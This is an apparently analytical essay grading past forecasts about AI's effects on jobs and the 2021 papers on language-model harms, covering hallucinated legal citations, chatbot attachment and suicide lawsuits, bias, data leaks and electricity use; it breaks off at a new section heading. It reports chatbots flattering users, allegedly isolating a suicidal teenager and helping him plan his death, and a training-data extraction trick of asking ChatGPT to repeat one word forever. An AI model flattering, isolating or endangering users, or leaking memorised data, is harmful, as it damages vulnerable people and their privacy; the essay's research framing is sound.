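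For "The Future of Employment" (2013), Frey and Osborne used O*NET, a US government database that rates the skills and abilities each occupation requires. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they chose 70 occupations they felt sure about and labelled each one automatable or not. An occupation counted as automatable only if existing equipment, given enough data, could do all of its tasks. They then picked nine O*NET ratings for things they thought machines did badly, which were finger dexterity, manual dexterity, working in cramped spaces, originality, knowledge of fine arts, and four social skills, including negotiation and caring for others.

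A statistical program learned how the nine ratings related to the 70 labels, then scored 702 occupations. For each occupation it estimated a number *f*, which is higher the more the job resembles those labelled automatable, and converted it into a probability:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−f))

An *f* of 0 gives a 50% probability of automation, and an *f* of 2 gives about 88%. Frey and Osborne called anything above 70% high risk, and those occupations accounted for 47% of American jobs in 2010. Another 19% of jobs were at medium risk, between 30% and 70%, and 33% were below 30%.

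Frey and Osborne tested their program by training it on half of the labels and having it predict the other half. Given one job labelled automatable and one labelled safe, it ranked them correctly about nine times out of ten. This shows that the program could predict the labels from the ratings, but not that the labels were right. Frey and Osborne acknowledged that nobody could know whether an occupation was automatable until someone had automated it.

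Frey and Osborne also did not forecast how many jobs would disappear. They wrote that machines could potentially do the work "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", or by about 2033. Even the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, the federal agency that counts jobs, described their paper in a 2022 article as forecasting a 47% decline in the total number of jobs.

Frey and Osborne expected machines to take over transport, office support and factory work first, along with many jobs in sales and services. Progress would then slow, because creative and social skills were harder to automate. They thought it unlikely that occupations requiring a lot of creativity would be automated "in the next decades". Image generators and ChatGPT arrived nine years after their forecast. Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu found that postings for writing and coding work on a large freelancing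 platform fell 21% relative to postings for more manual work within about eight months of ChatGPT's release. Image generators cut postings for graphic design and 3D modelling by 17%. Freelancers are only a small part of the workforce, but these are some of the jobs that Frey and Osborne expected to be automated last.

### Scoring people, patents and abilities

In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn objected that people with the same job title do different work. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a 98% probability of automation, but only 24% of these clerks worked with neither teamwork nor face-to-face contact. Arntz and her colleagues used a survey in which workers described their own tasks, estimated how those tasks related to Frey and Osborne's probabilities, and then scored each worker separately. Only 9% of jobs had a probability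 above 70%, both across the 21 countries they studied and in the United States.

Most of the gap comes from counting everyone in an occupation together. Suppose 100 people work in an occupation that scores 98%. The occupational method puts all 100 at high risk. If 76 of them spend enough time with other people to bring their own scores below 70%, the individual method counts only 24. But Arntz and her colleagues took their starting probabilities from Frey and Osborne, so their result can't show whether the original 70 labels were right. A later recalculation by OECD researchers, which Hyee summarises, put 14% of jobs at high risk on average and 10% in the United States. ZEW, the Mannheim institute where Arntz worked, applied the 9% to a period of two decades in *Digitisation Challenges Far Fewer Jobs in the OECD Than Expected*, so the forecast runs until about 2036.

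Michael Webb, then a doctoral student at Stanford, wanted a measure that did not depend on experts' opinions of what machines could do. In 2019 he extracted verb-noun pairs, such as "diagnose" and "disease", from the titles of AI patents. He then measured how common the pairs in each occupation's task descriptions were among the patents. When he did the same with patents for software and industrial robots, he found that the occupations most exposed to those technologies had since lost employment and pay. The workers most exposed to AI, by contrast, had more education and higher wages.

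In November 2019, Mark Muro, Jacob Whiton and Robert Maxim of Brookings used Webb's patent-based scores to argue that AI would mostly affect better-paid workers. By those scores, people with a bachelor's degree were more than five times as exposed as people who had only finished high school. This contradicted Frey and Osborne, whose high-risk jobs were mostly low-paid. But Webb's method overlooks some inventions, because companies don't patent everything they invent. OpenAI published GPT-2 as a paper and computer code, so a patent search could easily miss what it implied for writers.

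Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans started from human abilities instead. They published a first version in 2018 and a fuller one in 2021. They asked online gig workers how closely AI applications, such as translation and image recognition, related to each of 52 abilities in O*NET. An occupation's exposure is then a weighted average:

E = Σ (aⱼ × wⱼ) ÷ Σ wⱼ

Here aⱼ is how exposed ability j is to AI, and wⱼ is how much the occupation relies on that ability. If the only two abilities were understanding speech, with an exposure of 0.8, and physical strength, with an exposure of 0.1, a job with weights of 9 and 1 would score 0.73, and a job with weights of 2 and 8 would score 0.24. The score does not indicate whether AI will replace the people who do the job or make them more productive, and Felten and his colleagues did not claim that it did.

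### Five occupations compared

Webb's and Felten's scores rank occupations against each other and are not probabilities, so the middle columns of this table are rough. They come from applying each method's logic by hand to the main task of each job. Frey and Osborne's figures are the published ones. Arntz and her colleagues have no column because they scored workers rather than occupations. The job counts come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which took its radiologist figures from the American Medical Association.

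| Occupation | Frey and Osborne | Webb's logic: do AI patents cover the main task? | Felten's logic: does the job rely on exposed abilities? | US jobs, 2008 to 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketer | 99% | Barely: selling by phone | Yes: speech and language | 341,600 to 167,700 (−51%) |
| Long-haul truck driver | 79% | Yes: controlling vehicles | Less: partly physical | 1,798,400 to 1,958,800 (+9%) |
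| Computer programmer | 48% | Partly: analysing data more than writing code | Yes: reasoning and language | 426,700 to 250,300 (−41%) |
| Translator | 38% | Yes: machine translation | Yes: language | 50,900 to 76,100 (+49%) |
| Radiologist | 0.4%, the score for all physicians and surgeons | Yes: finding disease in images | Yes: reasoning and vision | 33,286 to 37,218 (+12%) |

None of the methods matches the last column. Frey and Osborne look best on telemarketers, but the bureau's economists attribute the decline in telemarketing jobs mostly to "do not call" registries and caller ID, and the loss of programming jobs mostly to offshoring. Both occupations had already lost about a third of their jobs between 1999 and 2009, so a forecaster could have predicted both declines by extending the trend.

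Employment since then better fits the predictions of the methods that singled out language. The bureau's economists expected the number of translators to grow from 77,400 in 2019 to 92,900 in 2029, but there were about 75,000 in 2024. The number of programmers had fallen to about 120,000 by then, though employers increasingly use the title "software developer" for similar work, and the bureau counts software developers separately, at well over a million. There were more than two million truck drivers, whose work Frey and Osborne considered twice as likely to be automated as translators'.

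### Did employment fall in the exposed jobs?

In a 2022 article, the Bureau of Labor Statistics examined 27 occupations that well-known books and papers had named as vulnerable to robots and AI. Total employment in these occupations grew 7.5% between 2008 and 2018, slightly more than the 6.6% growth in all jobs. Earlier computing had left ten of them, including cleaners and truck drivers, fairly untouched, and employment in these grew 13.9%. In the other 17, which older software and websites had already affected, it grew only 2.7%.

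The bureau's economists calculated how fast an occupation would have to shrink to justify the alarm. Their threshold was a loss of 25% of its jobs per decade, which leaves about 56% after two decades. Only about 15% of occupations shrank that fast between 1999 and 2018, and they held 9% of jobs in 1999. This is a good test of the claim that automation had already caused a sudden break in employment trends, but the figures end before the public had much access to text generators.

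The OECD's findings were closer to what the forecasters expected. Across 21 countries, employment grew by 6% between 2012 and 2019 in occupations at high risk of automation, compared with 18% in low-risk occupations. No country lost jobs overall. Hyee adds that countries with more jobs at risk in 2012 did not have slower employment growth afterwards. The scores therefore helped somewhat to predict which jobs would grow more slowly, but were of little use for predicting how many jobs a country would have.

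Employment can also grow while some workers lose their jobs, so Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, used monthly records of unemployment benefits from every US state between 2010 and 2020. They calculated unemployment risk for each group of occupations by dividing the number of people receiving benefits by the number receiving benefits plus the number employed. They tested how much of the variation in this risk each set of exposure scores could explain.

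Frey and Osborne's scores explained 0.1% of the variation. The best individual scores, from Arntz and her colleagues, explained 10.7%. The scores disagreed with each other, and on average one explained only about 11% of the variation in another. Combined in one model, the scores explained 29.8% of the variation in the outcome. When Frank and his colleagues added them to a model that already included education, skills, state and season, the explained share rose from 57.4% to 75.5%.

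The researchers take this large improvement as evidence that technology contributes to unemployment, but a score can improve a model without working as its inventors intended. In the full model, a higher Frey and Osborne probability of automation went with lower unemployment risk. The direction of such a relationship can flip when a model includes several overlapping measures, but this result hardly supports the original forecast. The benefit records also use very broad occupational groups, counting telemarketers with everyone else in sales, which makes any detailed score look worse than it is.

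Exposure alone can't show how many jobs will be lost, because cheaper work can create more demand. If AI reduces the labour needed for each piece of work by a share *s*, and demand grows by a share *g*, employment changes by a factor of (1 − *s*) × (1 + *g*). An AI that saves 30% of translators' time leaves their number unchanged if customers order 43% more translation. The exposure methods are all meant to estimate *s*, but none estimates *g*.

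### Radiologists and the forecasts with dates

In autumn 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of deep learning, told a conference, "People should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, a paper in a leading radiology publication also suggested that "in a few years there may be no specialty called radiology".

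In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. The ten years ended in the autumn of 2026, and the specialty is thriving. The United States had 36,493 radiologists working mainly in patient care in 2016 and 37,068 in 2019. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in diagnostic radiology, and radiologists' pay had risen sharply since 2016. Hinton told The New York Times that year that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only the analysis of images. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

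Hinton was partly right about image reading, but a student who took his advice would have missed a good career. AI can match specialists on many narrow tasks, and radiology accounts for most of the AI devices that American regulators have cleared. However, a study of three hospitals in Vancouver found that radiologists spent only about 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest consulting other doctors, supervising scans, carrying out procedures and teaching. Even if AI took over all the image reading, 56% growth in demand would keep employment unchanged, since 0.64 × 1.56 is about 1.

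In 2018 the World Economic Forum surveyed 313 large companies and estimated that machines could displace 75 million jobs by 2022 while 133 million new roles emerged. In 2020 it estimated that machines could displace 85 million jobs by 2025 while 97 million new roles emerged. These forecasts are hard to grade because no statistical office counts jobs displaced by machines around the world, and because the pandemic eliminated and then restored far more jobs than either forecast covered.

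In a less famous part of the 2020 forecast, which is easier to test, companies overestimated how quickly they would automate their own work. They estimated that machines did about a third of it and would do 47% by 2025. When the Forum asked again in 2023, the share was 34%, only one point higher than in 2020, and the companies now expected 42% by 2027. In the 2025 edition, they said that technology did 22% of tasks mostly by itself and shared another 30% with people. The question had changed, so the figures aren't fully comparable, but nothing suggests that machines reached 47%.

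The Forum did better on occupations. Its lists of shrinking jobs included data-entry clerks, bookkeepers and secretaries. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that office and administrative support will lose about 762,000 jobs, or 3.9%, from 2024 to 2034, the largest loss of any broad group. Those jobs had been shrinking for years, so they were again a fairly safe choice.

### The dispute about young workers

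Since August 2025, the debate about AI and jobs has centred on people who have just started work. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, use records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at firms that are in the data continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. They divide occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, mainly using ratings that other researchers made after ChatGPT's release.

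They find no sign of widespread job losses. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed group. Fortune (2026) also reports no large losses among workers of all ages. In the year to April 2026, employment fell by 0.2% in the most exposed occupations and rose by 0.1% in the least exposed.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The same calculation gave 15% in July 2025. The gap comes from employers hiring fewer young people, not dismissing more of them. It is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and older workers show no comparable gap.

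There are several reasons to hesitate before blaming AI. Exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic, and their decline relative to other jobs began before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020 and has since fallen about 30. About 13 of those 30 points reverse the pandemic gain, leaving 17 to explain. Interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, and some economists think this explains the drop in hiring better than AI does. Brynjolfsson and colleagues responded in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), and their newer estimates barely change when they account for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates.

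Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. In the paper's preferred sample, the most exposed jobs lost 18 points relative to the least exposed, but only 9 after an adjustment for the share of graduates in each occupation. In the newer sample, the same adjustment shrank the gap from 19 points to 6, and the remaining gap is not statistically significant. The payroll data can't show whether something other than AI is hurting young graduates, such as schooling disrupted by the pandemic, or whether AI mostly replaces what people learn at university, in which case the adjustment removes part of the real effect.

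National surveys also show a smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, with a margin of error that includes zero, compared with 13 points in the payroll data. The two sources match closely for professional, information and financial services but differ for education, health and public administration.

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard reached a more sceptical conclusion in Denmark in 2025. They surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Many workers used chatbots and saved about 3% of their time on average, but neither pay nor hours changed measurably, and the data ruled out an average effect of more than about 2%. The study is better evidence of cause than a comparison between occupations because it follows people and workplaces that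 adopted AI alongside others that did not.

The two findings can both be true. The Danish records ended in 2024 and mainly describe people who already had jobs, while the American gap has widened since then and comes from people who were not hired. Employers may also cut back on junior hiring because they expect AI to improve, even if they have not adopted it yet, and comparing adopters with other employers would miss that. I think AI probably accounts for some of the shortfall among young Americans, but the 19% is close to an upper limit on its share.

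The dispute also provides the best available test of the scores from before 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis with five other measures, including Felten's 2021 index and a 2018 measure by Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock of how suitable each occupation's tasks were for machine learning. With all five, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 10% to 13% in the most exposed group and rose in the least exposed. The two early scores therefore identified the right occupations before ChatGPT was released. But any score that ranks office work above manual work would do fairly well, and the effect of adjusting for education suggests that a list of graduate occupations might too.

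Ratings made after the technology arrived seem to describe its use well. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) compares use of the company's chatbot, Claude, to 2023 ratings of which tasks a language model could make at least twice as fast. Tasks rated fully feasible for a language model on its own account for 68% of use, and tasks rated not feasible account for 3%. This is a much easier test than forecasting, because the raters had already used the models.

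### Grades for the job forecasts

Researchers who based their forecasts on what AI could do with language and images picked occupations more accurately than those who based theirs on what machines had failed at. Nobody before 2022 seems to have forecast that the first visible effect would be on entry-level hiring.

| Forecast | Which jobs? | Did employment fall? | When? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne (2013): 47% of American jobs at high risk | Partly borne out: telemarketers and clerks, but creative work was not safe | Not judgeable: they forecast no job losses | Not judgeable before about 2033; the order was wrong for creative work |
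| Arntz and colleagues (2016): 9% of jobs at high risk | Partly borne out: the best single predictor of unemployment risk, but a weak one | Not judgeable: they forecast no job losses | Not judgeable before about 2036 |
| Hinton (2016): deep learning will outdo radiologists, so stop training them | Partly borne out: AI reads many images well, but that is a minority of the work | Not borne out: there are more radiologists | Not borne out: the ten years have passed |
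| World Economic Forum (2018): 75 million jobs displaced and 133 million created by 2022 | Partly borne out: clerical jobs shrank, as they already had been | Not judgeable: nobody counts displaced jobs worldwide | Not judgeable |
| World Economic Forum (2020): 85 million displaced and 97 million created by 2025 | Partly borne out: clerical jobs again | Not judgeable: nobody counts displaced jobs worldwide | Not borne out for the machines' share of work, the part that can be checked |
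| Felten, Raj and Seamans (2018 and 2021): jobs that rely on language and reasoning are most exposed | Borne out for young workers | Not judgeable: they forecast no job losses | Not judgeable: no date |
| Webb (2019) and Brookings (2019): AI reaches better-paid, better-educated workers | Borne out in broad terms | Not judgeable: they forecast no job losses from AI | Not judgeable: no date |

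## Did the 2021 papers on language models foresee the harms of chatbots?

Three papers published in 2021, when few people outside the field had talked to a language model, listed harms that these models could cause. Together they described most of the harms that people now associate with chatbots, but they were often wrong about how a harm would come about and almost never estimated its size.

### What the three papers warned of

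In the best known of the 2021 papers, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (March 2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues asked whether language models were getting too big. They objected to the energy that large models used and to training them on web pages that nobody had checked and that overrepresented some groups. GPT-2, for example, was trained on pages that Reddit users had linked to, and 67% of Reddit's American users were men.

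Their other objection gave the paper its title. They wrote that a language model strings words together by probability, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means governed by chance). Readers supply the meaning because they are used to text that somebody meant. Google told the co-authors it employed to withdraw the paper or take their names off it, and Timnit Gebru lost her job there in the dispute. In a later talk, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, Bender (2022) credited three contributors whom the paper does not list as authors.

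In August 2021 more than 100 researchers, mostly at Stanford University, published *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021). They introduced the term "foundation model" for a model that is trained on broad data and then adapted by others to many tasks. They warned that every product built on such a model inherits its flaws, and they expected propaganda and harassment to become cheaper. Stanford revised the text in July 2022, so some of its wording may be later than the forecast.

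The most systematic list came from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, in December 2021. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) described 21 risks in six areas and marked each one "observed" if others had already documented it, or "anticipated" if it needed more study.

| Area | Observed | Anticipated |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Stereotypes; norms that exclude people; toxic language; worse performance for some groups and languages | None |
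| Dangerous information | Leaking private data | Correctly guessing private facts; revealing sensitive information |
| Misinformation | False information; resulting harm, as in medicine or law; leading users to unethical or illegal acts | None |
| Malicious use | None | Disinformation; fraud; code for cyberattacks or weapons; surveillance and censorship |
| Conversation with users | Stereotypes, such as female "assistants" | Overreliance on human-like systems; exploiting users' trust |
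| Jobs, access and environment | Environmental harm; unequal access | Inequality and worse jobs; damage to creative work |

The 11 observed risks deserve less credit as forecasts. Some of the 10 anticipated risks have clearly materialized, with AI helping propagandists, fraudsters and hackers, but its effect on jobs is still disputed. Weidinger and colleagues left out risks that depended on abilities several years away.

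### False citations in court

Language models produce likely sentences, which are not always true. Weidinger and colleagues gave the example of a model trained on the sentences "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat", which may then assign quite a high probability to "Leila owns a cat". Legal citations are especially prone to this error because they all follow the same pattern of names, numbers and dates, which a model can fill in for a case that never existed.

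In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan punished two lawyers who had filed a brief full of cases ChatGPT had invented. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, notes that most decisions on invented material since then have involved people representing themselves. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, whom Willison quoted in October 2025, found the same in the United States and blamed the cost of lawyers. Lawyers still make the mistake too. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reported that a judge barred a Californian lawyer from a case and ordered payment of up to $10,000 in legal costs over fictitious citations in three filings.

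Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps the main count of such cases. He had recorded 2,334 by late November 2026, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. The number of new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of the year to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had added 117 by 23 November, which would put the full quarter at about 200, though late entries could raise that. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI tools and thinks there are not "that many cases, all things considered". His view is reasonable, since American state courts alone receive tens of millions of new cases a year.

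However, Charlotin's count in *AI Hallucination Cases* misses mistakes that nobody noticed, because it generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. Lee (2026) reached 100 British cases in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* by also including suspected ones. Hicks adds that AI can also write arguments that hurt the client, which are much harder to spot than a fake case.

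Weidinger and colleagues suggested that a model that is right 99% of the time could be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people would stop checking it. If a model is right a share *a* of the time and users catch a share *v* of its mistakes, the share of answers that are wrong and get through is

(1 − *a*) × (1 − *v*)

If a model is right half the time and users catch 99% of its mistakes, 0.5% of its answers are wrong and go unnoticed. If it is right 99% of the time but users catch only 20% of its mistakes, that share rises to 0.8%. The argument has a limit, though, because when a model is right 99.9% of the time, no more than 0.1% of its answers can do damage, even if nobody checks them. The fall in court cases during 2026 suggests that citations may be approaching that stage.

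DeepMind's researchers imagined a user who gets bad legal advice and unwittingly breaks the law, but they did not describe lawyers citing nonexistent sources to a judge. Bender and colleagues came close to this problem when they printed a GPT-3 answer about Dmitry Utkin, the commander of the Russian mercenary group Wagner, as an example of text that seems coherent. The answer wrongly describes him as a member of the Russian parliament, and the paper does not mention the error.

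Invented people also appear in the news. In June 2026 Techdirt reported that a site called News-USA Today had, within two months, quoted five non-existent experts from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

### Attachment to chatbots

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had spent months talking to one of its fictional characters. In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI, saying ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in his family and had helped him plan his death. OpenAI responded that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had pointed him to sources of help more than 100 times. Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed that November, four of them over suicides. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and several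 similar ones, so those cases will not establish whether a chatbot caused a death.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 1.2 million of 800 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The estimate shows how many people in danger were talking to a chatbot, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT made them suicidal, since about 5% of American adults report serious suicidal thoughts in a given year.

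The best experiment on dependence, by researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day reported more loneliness and emotional dependence and spent less time with other people. The researchers assigned the type of conversation at random but not the amount of use, so lonely people may have chosen to use it more.

Weidinger and colleagues mentioned suicide under two headings. They worried that a model might truthfully answer a question about suicide methods when it should have recommended a helpline. They also described a test in which a medical chatbot built on GPT-3 told a fictitious patient to end their life. Under a third heading, they warned that people might turn to human-like chatbots for therapy, and noted that users respond socially to a chatbot even when they know it is not human. The lawsuits describe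 these dangers in a single long conversation, but the paper did not connect them, and its example of psychological harm from human-like chatbots was disappointment.

The paper mostly attributed overreliance to users overestimating a chatbot's competence. Flattery seems to matter at least as much. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively agreeable, and said it had given too much weight to users' immediate reactions. Weidinger and colleagues came closer to foreseeing this when they compared chatbots to video recommendation systems, which can encourage excessive use.

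Weidinger and colleagues labelled overreliance "anticipated", which was cautious because Joseph Weizenbaum had already described people confiding in ELIZA, his simple chatbot from the 1960s, and the companion app Replika had been available since 2017. Several of the researchers later discussed emotional dependence at length in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024). Bender and colleagues named no particular harm, but they warned that systems built to mimic humans convincingly "bring risk of extreme harms".

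### Bias and shared mistakes

Weidinger and colleagues cited tests in which GPT-3 linked "Muslim" to "terrorist" 23% of the time. Companies have since trained their models to avoid such statements, but subtler bias remains. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that language models described African Americans in positive terms when asked about them directly, but assigned less prestigious jobs to speakers of African American English.

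Bias in hiring is less uniform than the 2021 papers implied. In 2025 Jiafu An and colleagues had language models score about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned names. The models favoured women over equally qualified men but gave Black men lower scores. These differences could change a candidate's chance of being hired by one to three percentage points. Bender and colleagues had expected models to repeat and amplify the web's prejudices. The preference for women probably has another source, perhaps AI companies' attempts to correct those prejudices.

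The Stanford researchers were more worried about everyone using the same few models, because a person wrongly rejected by one system might then be rejected everywhere. Elliot Kim and colleagues tested more than 350 language models in 2025 and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Switching to another company's model therefore protects people less than it seems to. The market is less concentrated than the Stanford researchers feared, since companies in several countries offer competing models and many can be downloaded.

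Blodgett and Madaio (2021) also criticized the Stanford report's optimism in *Risks of AI Foundation Models in Education*, arguing that foundation models were unlikely to deliver the promised benefits for learners and might make teaching more uniform. In the early evidence, the effects depend on how schools use the models. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish students either an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot designed to give hints, or neither. Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice but 17% worse in a later exam without it. The hints largely prevented that loss. The harm came from students relying on the chatbot for answers rather than from uniform teaching.

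### Leaks of private data

Bender and colleagues, and later Weidinger and colleagues, warned that models memorise parts of their training data and can reveal them. This had already happened with GPT-2, and it happened again with ChatGPT in 2023. When Milad Nasr and colleagues told ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, it eventually began to print memorised text, including people's contact details.

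The larger leaks since then have come from what users type. In the summer of 2025, journalists found thousands of ChatGPT conversations and more than 370,000 Grok conversations in Google's search results. Users had pressed a "share" button, many probably without realising that strangers could then find the page. Private conversations can also become evidence. i24NEWS's *Courtroom 'hallucinations'* (2026) reported a New York federal ruling that conversations with chatbots lack the legal privilege that protects conversations with a lawyer.

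Weidinger and colleagues anticipated that people would confide in chatbots. They worried that a chatbot might coax secrets out of its users, but millions of people volunteered theirs.

### Electricity

In 2021, UW News announced the Parrots paper in an article titled *Large computer language models carry environmental, social risks*, which warned of racism and environmental damage. The paper called environmental cost "the first consideration", and its main numbers were about training. For example, it cited an estimate by Emma Strubell and colleagues that an automated search for a better model design emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about 57 times an average person's annual emissions.

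Google's managers complained that the paper ignored gains in efficiency. In April 2021 David Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, calculated that the search had actually emitted about 3 tonnes. Google had an interest in a low figure, but it had run the search and knew which hardware it had used.

Patterson's team estimated that training GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt-hours. According to the International Energy Agency, the world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, enough to train GPT-3 about 377,000 times. In November 2026 the agency projected that their use would reach 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, or about 16% growth a year. It attributed roughly three-quarters of the increase, nearly 390 terawatt-hours, to AI facilities.

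None of the three papers gave a total that could be compared with these figures. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that foundation models "may very well become a significant contributor to carbon emissions" if they kept growing. They proposed that developers work out the value of a model *M* before using it:

V(M) = S(M) − C(M) − E(M) − O(M)

S is the benefit to society, C the damage done by the carbon, E the cost of the energy, and O other environmental costs. For the training of GPT-3, C is about $58,000, using the report's carbon price of $105 a tonne and Patterson's figure of 552 tonnes, and E is about $177,000 at the report's electricity price. Almost any useful model would pass this test. Bommasani and colleagues told developers to count the energy of running the model too, but testing one model at a time doesn't measure how much energy thousands of models will use together. Their suggestion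 that E could include strain on the electricity grid was more perceptive, as this strain has become a common complaint where data centres cluster.

Bender and colleagues thought that running models might eventually cost far more than training them, and Weidinger and colleagues expected the same. This was not yet true for OpenAI in 2024. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the company spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training that year and about $2 billion on serving its users.

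Ordinary chats also use less electricity than many people assume. Google reported in 2025 that a typical text request to Gemini used 0.24 watt-hours. At that rate, ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily requests would use about 0.2 terawatt-hours a year, less than a thousandth of what data centres use. This estimate is rough because it applies Google's figure to OpenAI's users, and long tasks use much more. Still, most data-centre demand probably comes from training, experiments, heavier uses and computing unrelated to AI.

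"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" gave residents of the Maldives and flood victims in Sudan as examples of people who would bear the environmental harm of large language models. Carbon emissions do harm them, but the International Energy Agency estimated that data centres produced only about 0.5% of the world's emissions from burning fuel in 2024. The United States accounted for about 45% of data centres' electricity use that year, so the strain on grids falls largely on people in a rich country.

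### Did the word "parrot" make the models look weaker than they were?

Bender and colleagues wrote that language models succeed only in tasks "that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form". In a 2020 paper, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller had asked GPT-2 to help someone facing a bear while armed with only a few sticks, and its replies were useless. Later models answer such questions sensibly. Language models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 and have gone well beyond it since. If they only manipulate form, then manipulating form can achieve much more than the 2021 paper led readers to expect.

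There is also some evidence against the claim that models have no "model of the world". Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, and found that it had developed an internal record of which pieces were where. Othello is far simpler than the world, but keeping track of the board is more than stitching together sequences of words.

The paper's low estimate of what language models could do probably narrowed its list of risks. The list includes biased text, extremist recruitment, leaked personal data and automatically written term papers, none of which requires a very capable system. It leaves out models that break into computer networks or do the work of junior staff. Doubting that models understand language doesn't have to lead to these omissions, though. Weidinger and colleagues cited Bender and Koller's argument that models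 lack any connection to the world beyond text, and still listed cyberattacks and job losses.

The sceptical view made other risks easier to foresee. Someone who expects fluent text to be empty of meaning will also expect invented citations and worry about lonely people befriending chatbots. Anyone who judged GPT-3 mainly by its impressive answers could easily have missed both risks.

Bender, Gebru, McMillan-Major and Mitchell have stood by their criticisms. In March 2023 they answered an open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful models, arguing that talk of hypothetical powerful minds distracted from exploited workers, copied data and the concentration of power in a few companies. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna repeated much of this argument in *The AI Con* (2025). Bender argues that impressive results don't demonstrate understanding, because the reader provides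 the meaning. That may be right, and better scores can't refute it. But when a model breaks into a company's network, the company suffers the same loss whether or not the model understood what it was doing.

### Grades for the 2021 papers

| Forecast | Did it happen? | When | Scale | By and against whom | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weidinger and colleagues: false information causes harm, as in medicine or law | Borne out | Borne out: already under way | Not judgeable: no quantity | Partly borne out: users, but also courts and opponents | Partly borne out: invented sources as well as bad advice |
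| Weidinger and colleagues: human-like chatbots lead to overreliance or unsafe use | Borne out, though its part in suicides is in dispute | Not judgeable: no date | Not judgeable: no quantity | Partly borne out: people in distress, but the paper did not single out teenagers | Partly borne out: flattery and attachment as well as misplaced trust |
| Bender and colleagues: models repeat and amplify the web's prejudices | Borne out | Borne out: already under way | Not judgeable: no quantity | Partly borne out: Black men lose, but some tests favour women | Partly borne out: later training changes the pattern |
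| Bommasani and colleagues: products built on a few models share their flaws | Partly borne out: models share many errors | Not judgeable: no date | Not judgeable: no quantity | Not judgeable: little evidence on who is rejected everywhere | Partly borne out: separate models make the same mistakes |
| Weidinger and colleagues: models leak private data | Borne out | Borne out: already under way | Not judgeable: no quantity | Borne out | Partly borne out: shared conversations exposed more than memorised data |
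| Bender and colleagues: larger models bring growing environmental costs | Borne out | Not judgeable: no date | Not judgeable: no total | Partly borne out: strain on grids falls largely on rich countries | Partly borne out: total use grew, but early figures for training were too high |

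## How well did the expert threat lists match what happened?

The 2021 papers dealt mostly with harm language models might do to their users and to society. Two earlier groups of experts had asked what criminals, terrorists and governments might do with AI. Brundage and colleagues described 19 scenarios in 2018, and a panel in London ranked 20 crimes in 2019. A complete list tests foresight better than a single famous warning, because the grader also has to count the entries people have forgotten.

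### How the two groups made their lists

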